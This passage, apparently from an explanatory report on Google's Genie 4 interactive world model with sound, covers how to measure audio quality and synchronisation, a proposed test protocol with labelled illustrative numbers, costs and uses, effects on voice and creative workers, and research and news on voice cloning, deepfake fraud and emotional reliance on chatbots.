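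If an embedding had only one number, the formula would be (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)², where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose real footsteps have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 3 and 0.5. The distance is then (2 − 3)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 1.25. The second term penalises a model that keeps producing nearly the same footstep, even if each one sounds real.

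The measure does not test whether each sound matches its picture, so randomly shuffling the soundtracks of a thousand clips would not change the score. VGGish, the network that Kilgour and colleagues used, takes mono sound at 16,000 samples a second, so it also cannot detect stereo errors or anything above 8,000 hertz.

Scores from small collections of sound also tend to come out too high. VGGish produces 128 numbers for each 0.96-second window, which gives a covariance matrix with 8,256 different entries to estimate, and an hour of sound supplies only 3,750 windows. A score from ten minutes of Genie 4 therefore isn't comparable with a published score from ten hours of something else. Some sounds, such as those of a racing dragon, have no real recordings to compare with.

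### Audio-video offset and the broadcast tolerances

Audio-video offset is the time between seeing an event and hearing it. Broadcasters have studied how much offset viewers tolerate, and the International Telecommunication Union published thresholds in Recommendation ITU-R BT.1359, *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998). The table lists these thresholds and converts them into frames at Genie 4's 24 frames a second.

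| | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers start to notice | 45 milliseconds (1.1 frames) | 125 milliseconds (3.0 frames) |
| Viewers stop accepting it | 90 milliseconds (2.2 frames) | 185 milliseconds (4.4 frames) |

Viewers tolerate late sound better than early sound because they are used to it. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, while light arrives almost at once, so someone watching a carpenter from 43 metres away hears each hammer blow about 125 milliseconds after seeing it. Nobody hears a blow before seeing it. Early sound also puts the effect before its cause, as when viewers hear a glass shatter just before it reaches the floor.

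If Genie 4 generates each slice of sound after its frame, any synchronisation errors will probably be late sound, for which the thresholds are looser. The thresholds apply only to the gap between picture and sound, so the delay between action and sound has to be measured separately. If picture and sound both respond half a second late to every key press, they are still perfectly synchronised.

To test lip sync, researchers often use SyncNet, a network that compares speech with mouth movements at different time shifts and picks the shift that fits best. For other sounds, a common choice is Synchformer, which picks one of 21 offsets between 2 seconds early and 2 seconds late, in steps of 0.2 seconds. Those steps are too coarse for the broadcast thresholds, because a good clip and a noticeably bad one can both have offsets between 0 and 0.2 seconds.

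Averages can also hide errors. If one footstep sounds 100 milliseconds early and the next 100 milliseconds late, the average offset is zero, but the average size of the error, ignoring direction, is 100 milliseconds. Neither figure covers a footstep that makes no sound, so a tester has to count missing sounds separately.

### Whether the sound fits the picture

A well-timed sound can still be the wrong one, such as a bark from a cat. To test this automatically, researchers use networks such as Meta's ImageBind, which learned to give similar embeddings to pictures and sounds that occur together. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings x and y:

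similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Suppose a picture of a dog has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a bark has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The sound of a flute with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0 against the same picture.

This score barely reflects when sounds occur or how many there are. Three barks score about as well as one, even if the dog opens its mouth only once. The score also falls when a model correctly adds the sound of a train that is out of view. A high score may only mean that the sound and the video both followed the prompt, so a tester also needs the shuffled-pair baseline that Jung and colleagues used.

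### Speech and voices

Word error rate measures how much of a known sentence a speech recogniser gets wrong:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the original sentence. Suppose a guard should say "The gate closes at ten past four" and the recogniser returns "The gate closes ten past five". The word "at" is missing and "four" has become "five", so the rate is 2/7, or 29%. The formula gives both errors the same weight, though only the second changes the closing time.

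The rate is only meaningful if the tester knows what the character was supposed to say. When Genie 4 or the guiding agent chooses the words, the tester has nothing to compare the transcript with. A good recogniser can also guess a slurred word from the words around it, which makes the speech seem clearer than it is. The score doesn't measure intonation or whether the right character is speaking, so a line can get a perfect result even when the wrong character says it.

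Speaker similarity covers part of that gap. A network trained to tell people apart converts two stretches of speech into embeddings, and the tester calculates their cosine similarity. To measure drift, the two stretches should come from the beginning and end of a session. A shout, a lot of background noise or a move into an echoing room can also lower the score, even if the voice hasn't drifted. The tester should therefore compare the score with those for the same character speaking twice in quick succession and for different characters saying the same sentence.

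### Listener ratings

People notice many faults that these measures miss. In a common method, listeners rate each recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers report the average, called the mean opinion score. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same average (3.4) as ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, but the first set suggests a model that sometimes fails completely. Ratings also depend on what else the listeners hear in the same study, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

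The biggest weakness of using human ratings to test a world model's sound is that raters usually watch a recording. Because someone else pressed the keys, they can't tell when footsteps come half a second late. To detect such delays, participants would have to control the world themselves and rate responsiveness separately from realism.

### Why clip benchmarks are not enough

*T2AV-Compass* (2025) combines several of these measures in one benchmark for models that generate video with sound from text. It tested 11 systems on 500 detailed prompts, using calculated scores for video quality, sound quality and the match between the two. A multimodal language model judged realism and whether each clip followed its prompt. Even the strongest systems fell well short of human-level realism, with persistent weaknesses in sound realism and fine synchronisation.

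Scores from such tests can rank models on the same prompts, but a user can't use them to predict how late a footstep will sound. Rahamim and colleagues reported a desynchronisation score of 1.078 for the original JavisDiT++. If that is an average error in seconds from a detector with Synchformer's 21 possible time offsets, it is no better than chance, because random guesses for a perfectly synchronised clip would be wrong by 1.05 seconds on average. Some of the error may come from the detector, since sounds like steady rain contain almost no timing cues.

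Benchmarks for clip generators can't test how a world model responds to actions, because clip generators don't take actions as input. A world model that ignored keyboard input could get a perfect score if its clips looked and sounded right. Testing the response requires at least two runs of the same scene that differ in one action. Clips of five or ten seconds are also too short to show whether a voice stays consistent for a minute.

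### A test for developers

Google offers Genie 4 through its API, so a developer's script can run the same session many times. The test below uses 60-second sessions, which fit within the shortest published limit.

The scene is a courtyard with a gravel path, a fountain on the left, a guard at a gate and a watermelon on a stone plinth. The watermelon comes from one of Google DeepMind's example prompts. The opening description is the same every time and doesn't mention footsteps, so if the model adds them, it isn't because the text asked for them.

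| Second | Scripted input | Expected sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Typed: the guard says "The gate closes at ten past four" | The sentence, in a voice that suits him |
| 12 | Forward key held for three seconds | Footsteps on gravel that stop when the feet do |
| 20 | Typed: the watermelon falls off the plinth | One heavy thud as it lands |
| 27 | Turn left to face the fountain | Water moves from the left to the centre |
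| 32 | Turn round, walk away, then come back | Water fades and returns as before |
| 52 | Typed: the guard repeats his sentence | The same words in the same voice |

The footsteps are the best test of whether the sound responds to the user, because they depend on a key press and no typed instruction describes them. For comparison, half of the sessions omit the key press at second 12. If the gravel still crunches at that point, the model adds footsteps to gravel paths whether or not anybody walks. Twenty sessions with the key press and twenty without it would fit within the 50 requests a day that 凤凰网 reports for the lowest paid tier, if each session counts as one request.

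The developer's software should record key presses, frames and sound on the same clock. One person then marks the frame in which the foot lands, with the sound off. A second person, who has not seen the picture, marks the start of the crunch, because having seen the picture would influence where they heard it. A frame lasts almost as long as the 45-millisecond threshold for early sound, so one footstep near that threshold is weak evidence of whether the sound is early. Averages over many footsteps are more precise.

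The fountain tests stereo as well as memory. The level difference between the channels in decibels is 20 · log₁₀(L/R), where L and R are the left and right amplitudes. If the left channel starts with twice the amplitude of the right, the difference is about 6 decibels, and it should fall to about 0 when the user faces the water.

The courtyard may suit the model, so testing two more scenes would make the results more general. DeepMind's room full of porcelain animals has creaking floorboards. Its railway platform has a crowd, which makes a single voice harder to follow.

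### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the calculations and are not measurements of Genie 4. A positive offset means the sound came after the visible footfall. Each word-error count is out of seven. The last two columns compare the guard's two sentences and the fountain before and after the walk.

| Session | Key press to visible footfall (ms) | Offset of sound (ms) | Word errors at start | Word errors at end | Voice similarity | Fountain similarity |
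|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | +40 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 580 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 650 | +150 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 600 | No footstep | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 660 | +10 | 0 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The timing of the four audible footsteps is off by an average of 65 milliseconds, ignoring direction. The signed average, (40 − 60 + 150 + 10) / 4 = +35 milliseconds, looks better because offsets in opposite directions partly cancel. Only sessions 1 and 5 have offsets too small for viewers to notice, so the success rate is 2 out of 5, counting the silent footstep as a failure. The offsets in sessions 2 and 3 are noticeable but still acceptable by broadcast standards.

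The visible footfall comes 620 milliseconds after the key press on average, which includes the time the leg takes to swing. The tester adds each session's sound offset to its footfall delay to get the delay of the sound, which is 650, 520, 800 and 670 milliseconds, or 660 on average. If footsteps were audible in one of five comparison sessions without the key press, the key press would have raised the rate from 20% to 80%.

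**Speech.** The guard's first sentence has 1 error in 35 words (3%), and his last has 7 in 35 (20%). The increase could be due to elapsed time or the edits in between, since DeepMind warns that both make visual drift more noticeable. A second version of the test could add several typed edits that shouldn't affect his speech, such as changing the colour of his coat, without making the session longer. If the errors rose further, the edits would be at least partly responsible.

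The average voice similarity is 0.68, but no session is close to that figure. If the same guard scores 0.85 when he speaks twice in a row, and guards from different sessions score 0.40, then he nearly keeps his voice in sessions 1, 2 and 4 but ends up sounding like another man in session 5.

**Memory of the place.** The fountain's average similarity of 0.74 is evidence of memory only if fountains from different sessions score clearly lower. If they score 0.73, the fountain the user comes back to is hardly more like the original than any other fountain, and the model would have generated another typical fountain rather than the same one.

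Five sessions are too few for firm conclusions. With audible footsteps in 4 out of 5 sessions, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 96%. The interval narrows to 58% to 92% with 16 out of 20 sessions, and to 71% to 87% with 80 out of 100.

The tester should also record the network's round-trip time and repeat some sessions from a second location. A longer round trip will delay the response to the key press, but it should not change the offset between footfall and crunch, because picture and sound travel over the same connection. If the offset does change, the fault is probably in delivery or playback, not in the model.

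## What are worlds with sound and speech useful for, and what do they cost?

Sound adds most to a generated world when users need to hear words or notice something out of sight. Google has named several uses for Genie 4, but most of the evidence for them comes from the company's plans and from experiments with other simulators. Genie 4 costs about $6 a minute, which is cheap for drafting a scene but expensive for training an agent.

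### Drafting film scenes

Directors often plan scenes with previsualisation, a rough animated version made before the shoot. Google is promoting Genie 4 for previsualisation, early game prototypes and robot training, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told TechCrunch that testers had used the model to try out camera angles and dialogue.

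Speech helps with timing a scene. Suppose an actor has to finish a 15-word line while crossing a room. At 2.5 words a second, the line takes six seconds, but the walk takes four. A director would notice the mismatch immediately in a draft with speech, whereas with a silent draft somebody has to read the line aloud while watching.

Comparing camera angles is harder. Conventional previsualisation software stores the animated scene, so a director can replay the same six seconds from the window and then from the door. Genie 4 generates each moment only once. If the director moves the camera and asks the actor to repeat the line, the model generates a new performance, perhaps with a longer pause or a different tone. The director can't tell whether the second version works better because of the angle or the acting.

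Film-makers who use AI already discard a lot of material. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) describes how Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* in 242 hours, an average of one shot every four and a half minutes. Live steering could reduce the waste, because a director can correct a scene while it runs instead of starting again. But Mendiboure considers the script the most important part of any film, and Genie 4 can help with that only by letting the writer hear how a scene might sound.

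### Game prototypes and building designs

Some game ideas depend on sound. If a player has to hide from a creature they can hear but not see, a designer can't tell from a silent prototype whether the game is frightening. With Genie 4, the designer could try the idea in minutes without recording any sound effects.

The prototype would be less useful for testing the rules. The player might open the cupboard that the growling came from and find only coats, because no stored object links the sound to a creature. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects future "hybrid world models" to combine Genie with code and text written by Gemini, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. In such a system, code could track the creature's position and health while Genie generated its appearance and growl.

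A studio that likes its prototype also has to rebuild it, because Genie 4 produces no 3D models to import into a game engine and mixes the growl, the wind and the player's footsteps into one stereo soundtrack. The team can keep a recording as a reference for its artists and sound designers.

Google also intends the model for visualising spatial ideas, 凤凰网 reports. An architect could walk a client through a proposed classroom, but the client shouldn't rely on its echo. Acousticians estimate how long sound lingers in a room with Sabine's formula:

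T = 0.161 · V / A

T is the time in seconds for a sound to fade by 60 decibels, V is the volume in cubic metres, and A is the absorption, measured as the area in square metres of a perfectly absorbing surface with the same effect. A classroom of 200 cubic metres with an absorption of 20 square metres has a T of 1.6 seconds, long enough to blur speech. An absorbent ceiling that raises A to 60 reduces T to 0.5 seconds. The absorbent ceiling may look almost identical to an ordinary one, so a model that infers sound from appearance could give both rooms the same typical classroom echo.

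### Rehearsal and journalism

Genie's researchers told heise online in May 2026 that they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation. DeepMind also hoped to use Genie 3 for education and training experts to make decisions in complex situations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. These plans were for a silent model, but people in an emergency learn a lot from sounds, such as an alarm or a colleague shouting in the next room. A silent simulation has to show that information as text, which also reveals to the trainee that it matters.

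With sound, trainees can practise picking out the important noise themselves, but an instructor can't guarantee that everyone hears the same thing, because sessions with the same opening description can develop differently. Trainees may also learn something false, for example if a simulated fire alarm stops whenever somebody opens a door. An instructor would have to check each session, and it would be risky to use the results to grade trainees.

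Genie 4 is poorly suited to rehearsing conversations while users have to type. The exchange with the railway inspector took 13.6 seconds, most of it typing, so a two-minute session fits eight such exchanges, at about $1.50 each. Someone preparing for a job interview would get more practice from a voice assistant such as Gemini Live, which doesn't simulate a room but lets them speak.

Journalists could use a generated world to show how a street or building was laid out during an event, though neither gen-ai.news nor 凤凰网 lists journalism among the uses that Google is promoting. Sound can make the result worse, because the model would have to invent the crowd's shouts and any speech, and the audience could mistake them for a recording. A newsroom would do better to mute the generated sound and add real recordings, clearly labelled.

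### Agents that can hear

Google DeepMind has intended Genie's worlds for training agents since Genie 2, and it tested SIMA, its agent for playing video games, in Genie 3. SIMA worked from screen images and written instructions, and an agent with only those inputs would gain nothing from Genie 4's audio. An agent that can hear might learn to find a ringing phone in another room, or to notice from the sound that a machine has jammed.

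Much of the research on this kind of navigation builds on *SoundSpaces* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which added sound to 3D scans of real homes and other buildings. For many pairs of positions in each building, the researchers simulated how sound travels from one to the other, including its reflections off walls and furniture. An agent heard the result through two virtual ears and learned by trial and error to walk to the source. The researchers scored it with a measure called SPL, success weighted by path length:

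SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of attempts. For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal in 12 metres when the shortest route is 9 metres scores 0.75 for that attempt.

In one comparison, an agent with a depth camera was given the direction and distance of its goal. Letting it also hear the goal raised its SPL (success weighted by path length) from about 0.60 to 0.71 in one set of scanned homes. Sound that comes through a doorway gives the agent some information about the route, while the straight-line direction to the goal can lead into a wall.

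Hearing can also help a robot handle objects. In *Play it by Ear* (2022), Du, Lee and colleagues put a microphone on a robot's gripper and taught the robot tasks in which the camera's view was blocked. One task was to pull keys out of a bag, which the robot could hear when it touched them. The robot succeeded in 70% of attempts, a rate the researchers describe as 50% higher than that of a robot trained without sound.

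These experiments used recorded or physically simulated sound. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested generated sound in *The Sound of Simulation*, the closest evidence for Genie 4. They simulated a robot pouring liquid and used a generative model to create a soundtrack from the video. The robot trained on picture and sound together, without any data from a real robot, and could then pour real liquids into unfamiliar containers.

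The result shows that generated sound can be accurate enough to teach a real skill. But a physics simulator controlled the robot, the container and the liquid, and the generative model supplied only the sound. Genie 4 generates both the events and the sound, so a mistake in the liquid's movement could affect what the robot sees and what it hears.

### Correct and plausible sound

Training in a simulator transfers to the real world only if the sounds correctly indicate where things are, what they are made of and what has happened. A sound can seem realistic to a person and still be wrong about one of these.

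**Position.** Suppose a robot has two microphones 20 centimetres apart. Sound from a source to one side reaches the nearer microphone first, by

delay = d · sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the microphones, θ is the source's angle from straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound, 343 metres a second. For a source at 30 degrees the delay is 0.29 milliseconds, or seven samples at 24,000 samples a second. If a world model generated a delay of four samples instead, the sound would match a source at about 17 degrees. For a phone five metres away, that is an error of more than a metre. A person watching on a laptop would hardly notice, but a robot that learned from many such examples would turn the wrong way in a real house.

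Pouring makes a higher note as a glass fills, because the column of air above the liquid gets shorter. The note's frequency is roughly c / 4L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the height of the air column. At 10 centimetres it is about 860 hertz, and at 5 centimetres about 1,700. Suppose the generated note rises convincingly but too slowly, reaching only 1,200 hertz when 5 centimetres of air remain. A robot that learns to stop at that note will stop pouring a real drink with about 7 centimetres of air left.

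A sound has to come from something that exists in the world. If a phone rings behind the left door but the agent finds it behind the right door half the time, the ringing doesn't help the agent find it. The agent will learn to ignore the ringing and may then ignore real phones too. This is a realistic concern because Jung and colleagues found that sound and picture often disagree after vague prompts, although they did not test Genie 4.

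Even a physical simulator gets some sounds wrong. In *Sim2Real Transfer for Audio-Visual Navigation with Frequency-Adaptive Acoustic Field Prediction*, Chen, Ramos and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and real sound in separate frequency bands. Their system chose which band to use based on how closely the simulation matched reality in that band and how much energy the sound had there. This improved its predictions on real recordings, and a real robot then found objects by their sound. Developers could use the same approach with Genie 4, but they would first need real recordings that match its scenes.

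Agents are also harder to score in Genie 4. Success weighted by path length (SPL) requires the goal's position and the shortest route to it, which SoundSpaces takes from its building scans. Genie 4 stores no map, so another model would have to determine from the generated frames whether the agent had reached the phone. The agent would then be trained on any mistakes that model made.

### Session limits and quotas

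The two-minute cap and the inability to resume a session limit directors less than developers of agents. A director can save a recording and start again, but an agent that needs ten minutes to search a building can't finish the task. Its developers also can't return to the moment before a mistake to try another action, as they could in an ordinary simulator, which can save its complete state.

Quotas also limit how much experience an agent can collect. The totals in the table are correct only if every session lasts the full two minutes and counts as one request. They will be lower if typed instructions count as separate requests.

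| Paid tier | Simultaneous sessions | Requests a day | Hours of world a day | Days to collect 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1.7 | 600 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 | 8.3 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 33.3 | 30 |

The daily limit restricts use far more than the limit on simultaneous sessions. Ten sessions running all day would produce 240 hours of world, about seven times what the third tier allows. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists reserved capacity and volume discounts for large customers through its enterprise service, so a robotics company might be able to negotiate different terms.

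### The price of a scene

Google charges $17.50 per million output tokens for Genie 4's video, and that price includes stereo sound, according to 凤凰网. With 240 tokens per frame, the cost of a minute is

240 × 24 × 60 = 345,600 tokens

345,600 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 = $6.05

Muting the sound would therefore save no money, and the price is no guide to how much of Google's computing cost comes from audio. Genie 4's price per token is close to what Google charges for text from its large language models, $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Neon and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Genie 4 is expensive because it produces 5,760 tokens per second.

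The next table compares it with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Google's video generator, at $0.07 a second.

| Length | Genie 4 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.10 | $0.07 |
| 1 minute | $6.05 | $4.20 |
| 2 minutes | $12.10 | $8.40 |
| 1,000 hours | $362,880 | $252,000 |

Genie 4 costs 44% more per second than Omni. If a director knows exactly which eight-second shot they want, Omni is cheaper at $0.56 a clip, as long as one of the first few attempts succeeds. A minute in Genie 4 may replace several clips when the director is exploring a scene.

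Input adds almost nothing to the cost. Text and reference images cost $1.50 per million tokens, so a 500-token description costs less than a tenth of a cent. Text output costs $9 per million tokens, or about one cent per thousand.

Developers can spend much more by accident. According to 凤凰网, closing the web page or losing the connection doesn't immediately stop the session, and Google keeps charging until the developer's software explicitly ends it. If somebody leaves after 20 seconds and the world keeps running to the two-minute limit, the bill is $12.10 instead of $2.02. A thousand such visitors would cost the developer about $10,000 extra.

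### The price of training an agent

A thousand hours of Genie 4 would take 30,000 full sessions and cost $362,880, not counting the computers that run and train the agent. Google offers a 50% discount on some models for batch jobs, which it processes later. Batch processing would not suit this training, because the world has to respond to each action as the agent takes it.

Agents that learn by trial and error can need far more than a thousand hours. In *DD-PPO* (2019), Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues trained a navigation agent on 2.5 billion steps, which they equate to 80 years of human experience. Their conventional simulator produced those steps in under three days with 64 graphics processors. The same 80 years in Genie 4 would cost about $254 million at the listed price.

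Developers are therefore more likely to use Genie 4 for a small part of the process. They could train an agent in a cheap simulator, then test it in Genie 4 on a few hundred unusual scenes, such as a kitchen with a smoke alarm and a shouting child. Five hundred one-minute tests would cost $3,024. Google can train agents at its own computing cost, which may be much lower than the price it charges customers.

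### Effects on creative and voice work

Supporters of AI tools argue that the tools let people try ideas they couldn't otherwise afford. Mendiboure had wanted to make *Catacombs* for ten years. Martin Scorsese has promoted generative AI for storyboarding, and he advises Black Forest Labs, the company whose technology he praised (Jezebel, *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding*, 2026). Storyboards are used to plan a film, so an artist may lose work, but the audience never sees the generated images.

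Audiences may be less receptive to a finished product. China's first fully AI-generated feature film opened with 10,000 screenings but struggled at the box office, gen-ai.news reported in October 2026. One film is weak evidence, because a poor script or poor marketing could also explain the result.

Game workers have become more critical of generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* survey, 52% of respondents said it was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. The survey came out before Genie 4, so it reflects their view of AI tools in general.

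The threat to voice actors depends on the kind of work. Game studios often use temporary voices in prototypes, sometimes recorded by their own staff, and Genie 4 could replace these without taking a paid job from an actor. It competes more directly with the groups of actors whom film and game companies hire for background voices, such as the murmur of a restaurant or a crowd, because it can generate that sound without a script. A leading role is harder to replace because it needs the same voice and precise direction over many hours, far longer than a two-minute Genie 4 session.

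SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike against major video game companies in July 2024, largely over AI. The contract its members approved a year later requires companies to get a performer's consent for a digital replica and disclose how they will use it, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. These rules help actors whose voices a studio wants to copy, but they offer less protection to actors who lose a day's work recording crowd voices because a studio uses a model whose voices don't resemble anyone in particular.

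## What harms can generated human voices add?

Generated speech lets a world model attribute words to a person it depicts and have that person answer the user. Speech can make explicit a threat, a confession or a request for money that a picture could only hint at. A voice also changes how people treat the speaker. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* in which people who heard a speaker, rather than reading a transcript, judged the speaker more employable and were less likely to dehumanise somebody they disagreed with. They expect realistic synthetic voices to have similar effects.

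Coverage of Genie 4's first weeks includes no reports of anyone harmed by its voices, but this is weak evidence of safety because subscribers have had so little time with the model. The evidence about the risks comes instead from voice-cloning services, video generators, chatbots, and talking characters in games and toys.

### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. To deceive a listener, it has to sound both human and like that person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from each speaker's recorded answers to just two prompts.

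In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that some of the voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, 100% of the pairs with two real recordings of one speaker, and 11% of the pairs with different people who had similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time.

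Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and people did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. They also warn that people outside a laboratory listen less closely and may be easier to fool.

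Genie 4's characters may not copy anyone's voice, so it matters whether listeners can also recognise generic AI voices, which have no human original. Lavan and colleagues compared 40 human voices with 40 clones and 40 generic voices, also made with ElevenLabs. In each of three experiments, 50 British listeners heard one sentence per voice.

| Voices in the experiment | Human voices judged human | Clones judged human | Generic AI voices judged human |
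|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

A standard measure of how well people can tell two things apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of human voices that listeners call human, and F is the share of AI voices that they call human. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. If d′ is 0, listeners cannot tell human voices from AI voices. For the experiment with clones, the shares in the table give a d′ of 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10. This matches the average that Lavan and colleagues report, which is not reliably different from zero. For generic voices, they report an average of 1.30.

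Convincing fake voices can also make people doubt real speakers. Listeners heard the same 40 human voices in every experiment, but called them human 81% of the time alongside generic voices and only 62% of the time alongside clones.

Practice may not help people much in detecting generated voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI-generated speech, but the listeners still couldn't tell it from human speech.

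These results suggest that people would recognize many generic voices as generated in a quiet test. Genie 4's speech differs because it comes with a face, other sounds and a reason for the character to be talking. Lavan and colleagues also cut breaths and noise from all their clips, including the human ones, which removed some clues listeners might use. The study's voices were made with 2024 tools, and newer tools are probably more convincing.

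### Can Genie 4 imitate a real person?

Users can upload a picture and direct a character's speech with text, according to Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie*. They have no way to upload a voice sample, so they apparently cannot clone a voice in the usual way. Google says its separate speech model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, released in September 2026, can replicate a voice "with consent verification".

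A model that learned a voice in training may still be able to imitate it without a recording from the user. Video generators have done this. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, some of its videos reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. In February 2026, TechNode reported that ByteDance had suspended a feature of its video generator Seedance 2.0 after a Chinese technology reviewer, Pan Tianhong, uploaded only a photo of himself and got back a voice nearly identical to his own.

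Pan has published many videos, so the model could have learned to connect his face with his voice. Genie 4 might do the same with a celebrity, unless Google's filters stop it. Google has not published a test of this.

The model would have much less information about a private person's voice. A face gives rough clues to age and sex, but it doesn't reveal an accent or a habit of pausing before names. A character based on a photo of somebody's sister would probably speak in a plausible voice that her family would immediately recognise as wrong, but strangers would not. If a fake video shows a local official taking a bribe, most viewers may never have heard the official speak, so any suitable voice would do.

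### Fake calls and fabricated events

Existing tools are better than Genie 4 for fake phone calls. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. As Barrington and colleagues recount, a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the recording, and the cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. The consultant was fined $6 million. The call lasted 40 seconds and needed no picture, so a simulated world would have added expense without making it more convincing.

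Live conversation is harder still, because Genie 4 has no microphone input and a fraudster would have to type every answer while the victim waited. But fraudsters may not need it. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance.

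Genie 4 offers more than Google's video generator, Gemini Omni Flash, to someone who wants to fabricate an event. The preview version of Omni Flash made clips of three to ten seconds, and Google now lets users extend a clip to 40 seconds. Genie 4 can run for up to two minutes without a cut, while crowds shout and bystanders comment on the action. One of Google DeepMind's demonstration prompts, for a skier racing downhill, includes the phrase "true found-footage feeling". The same style could make an invented explosion look like a witness's phone recording. Even before Genie 4, Google let Project Genie users download a video of their session.

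In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as videos or as detailed transcripts. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the event in it had taken place than those who read the transcript, but the videos changed attitudes only slightly more than the transcripts did.

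A longer video also gives viewers more chances to find a mistake. Barrington and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Groh and colleagues in which people recognised fake political speeches better when they had video as well as sound. In a two-minute Genie 4 scene, a parked car might change colour or a witness's voice might drift. Local people could also notice a missing building.

Journalists often check footage by looking for the same event from another angle. A forger couldn't easily generate a second angle with Genie 4, because a new session would produce a different explosion, crowd and shouts. Putting a false caption on real footage of an old explosion would also be easier. Genie 4 therefore helps a forger only with long, continuous footage of something no camera has recorded, shown to viewers who won't check it carefully.

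### Emotional reliance

A character that listens, replies in a warm voice and never gets impatient could encourage a user to rely on it for company. The best experimental evidence on the effect of voice comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks in one of three forms: text, a neutral voice or an expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal ones or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people.

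The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot and used it for about five minutes a day on average. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

In the trial's first reported results, people who used a voice chatbot initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who used a text chatbot. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The differences were small, and the trial doesn't show that adding a voice makes people lonelier.

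The outcomes were more closely related to how much people used the chatbot than to its form. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But while the researchers assigned the form and the topic, participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, so this part of the result, like an ordinary survey, can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes.

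A much larger Gallup survey questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but this survey can't show whether AI made anyone lonelier either. Most of those who used AI for company also had human friends, since about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

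Lawsuits have alleged much more serious harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to protect him. She also sued Google because it had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

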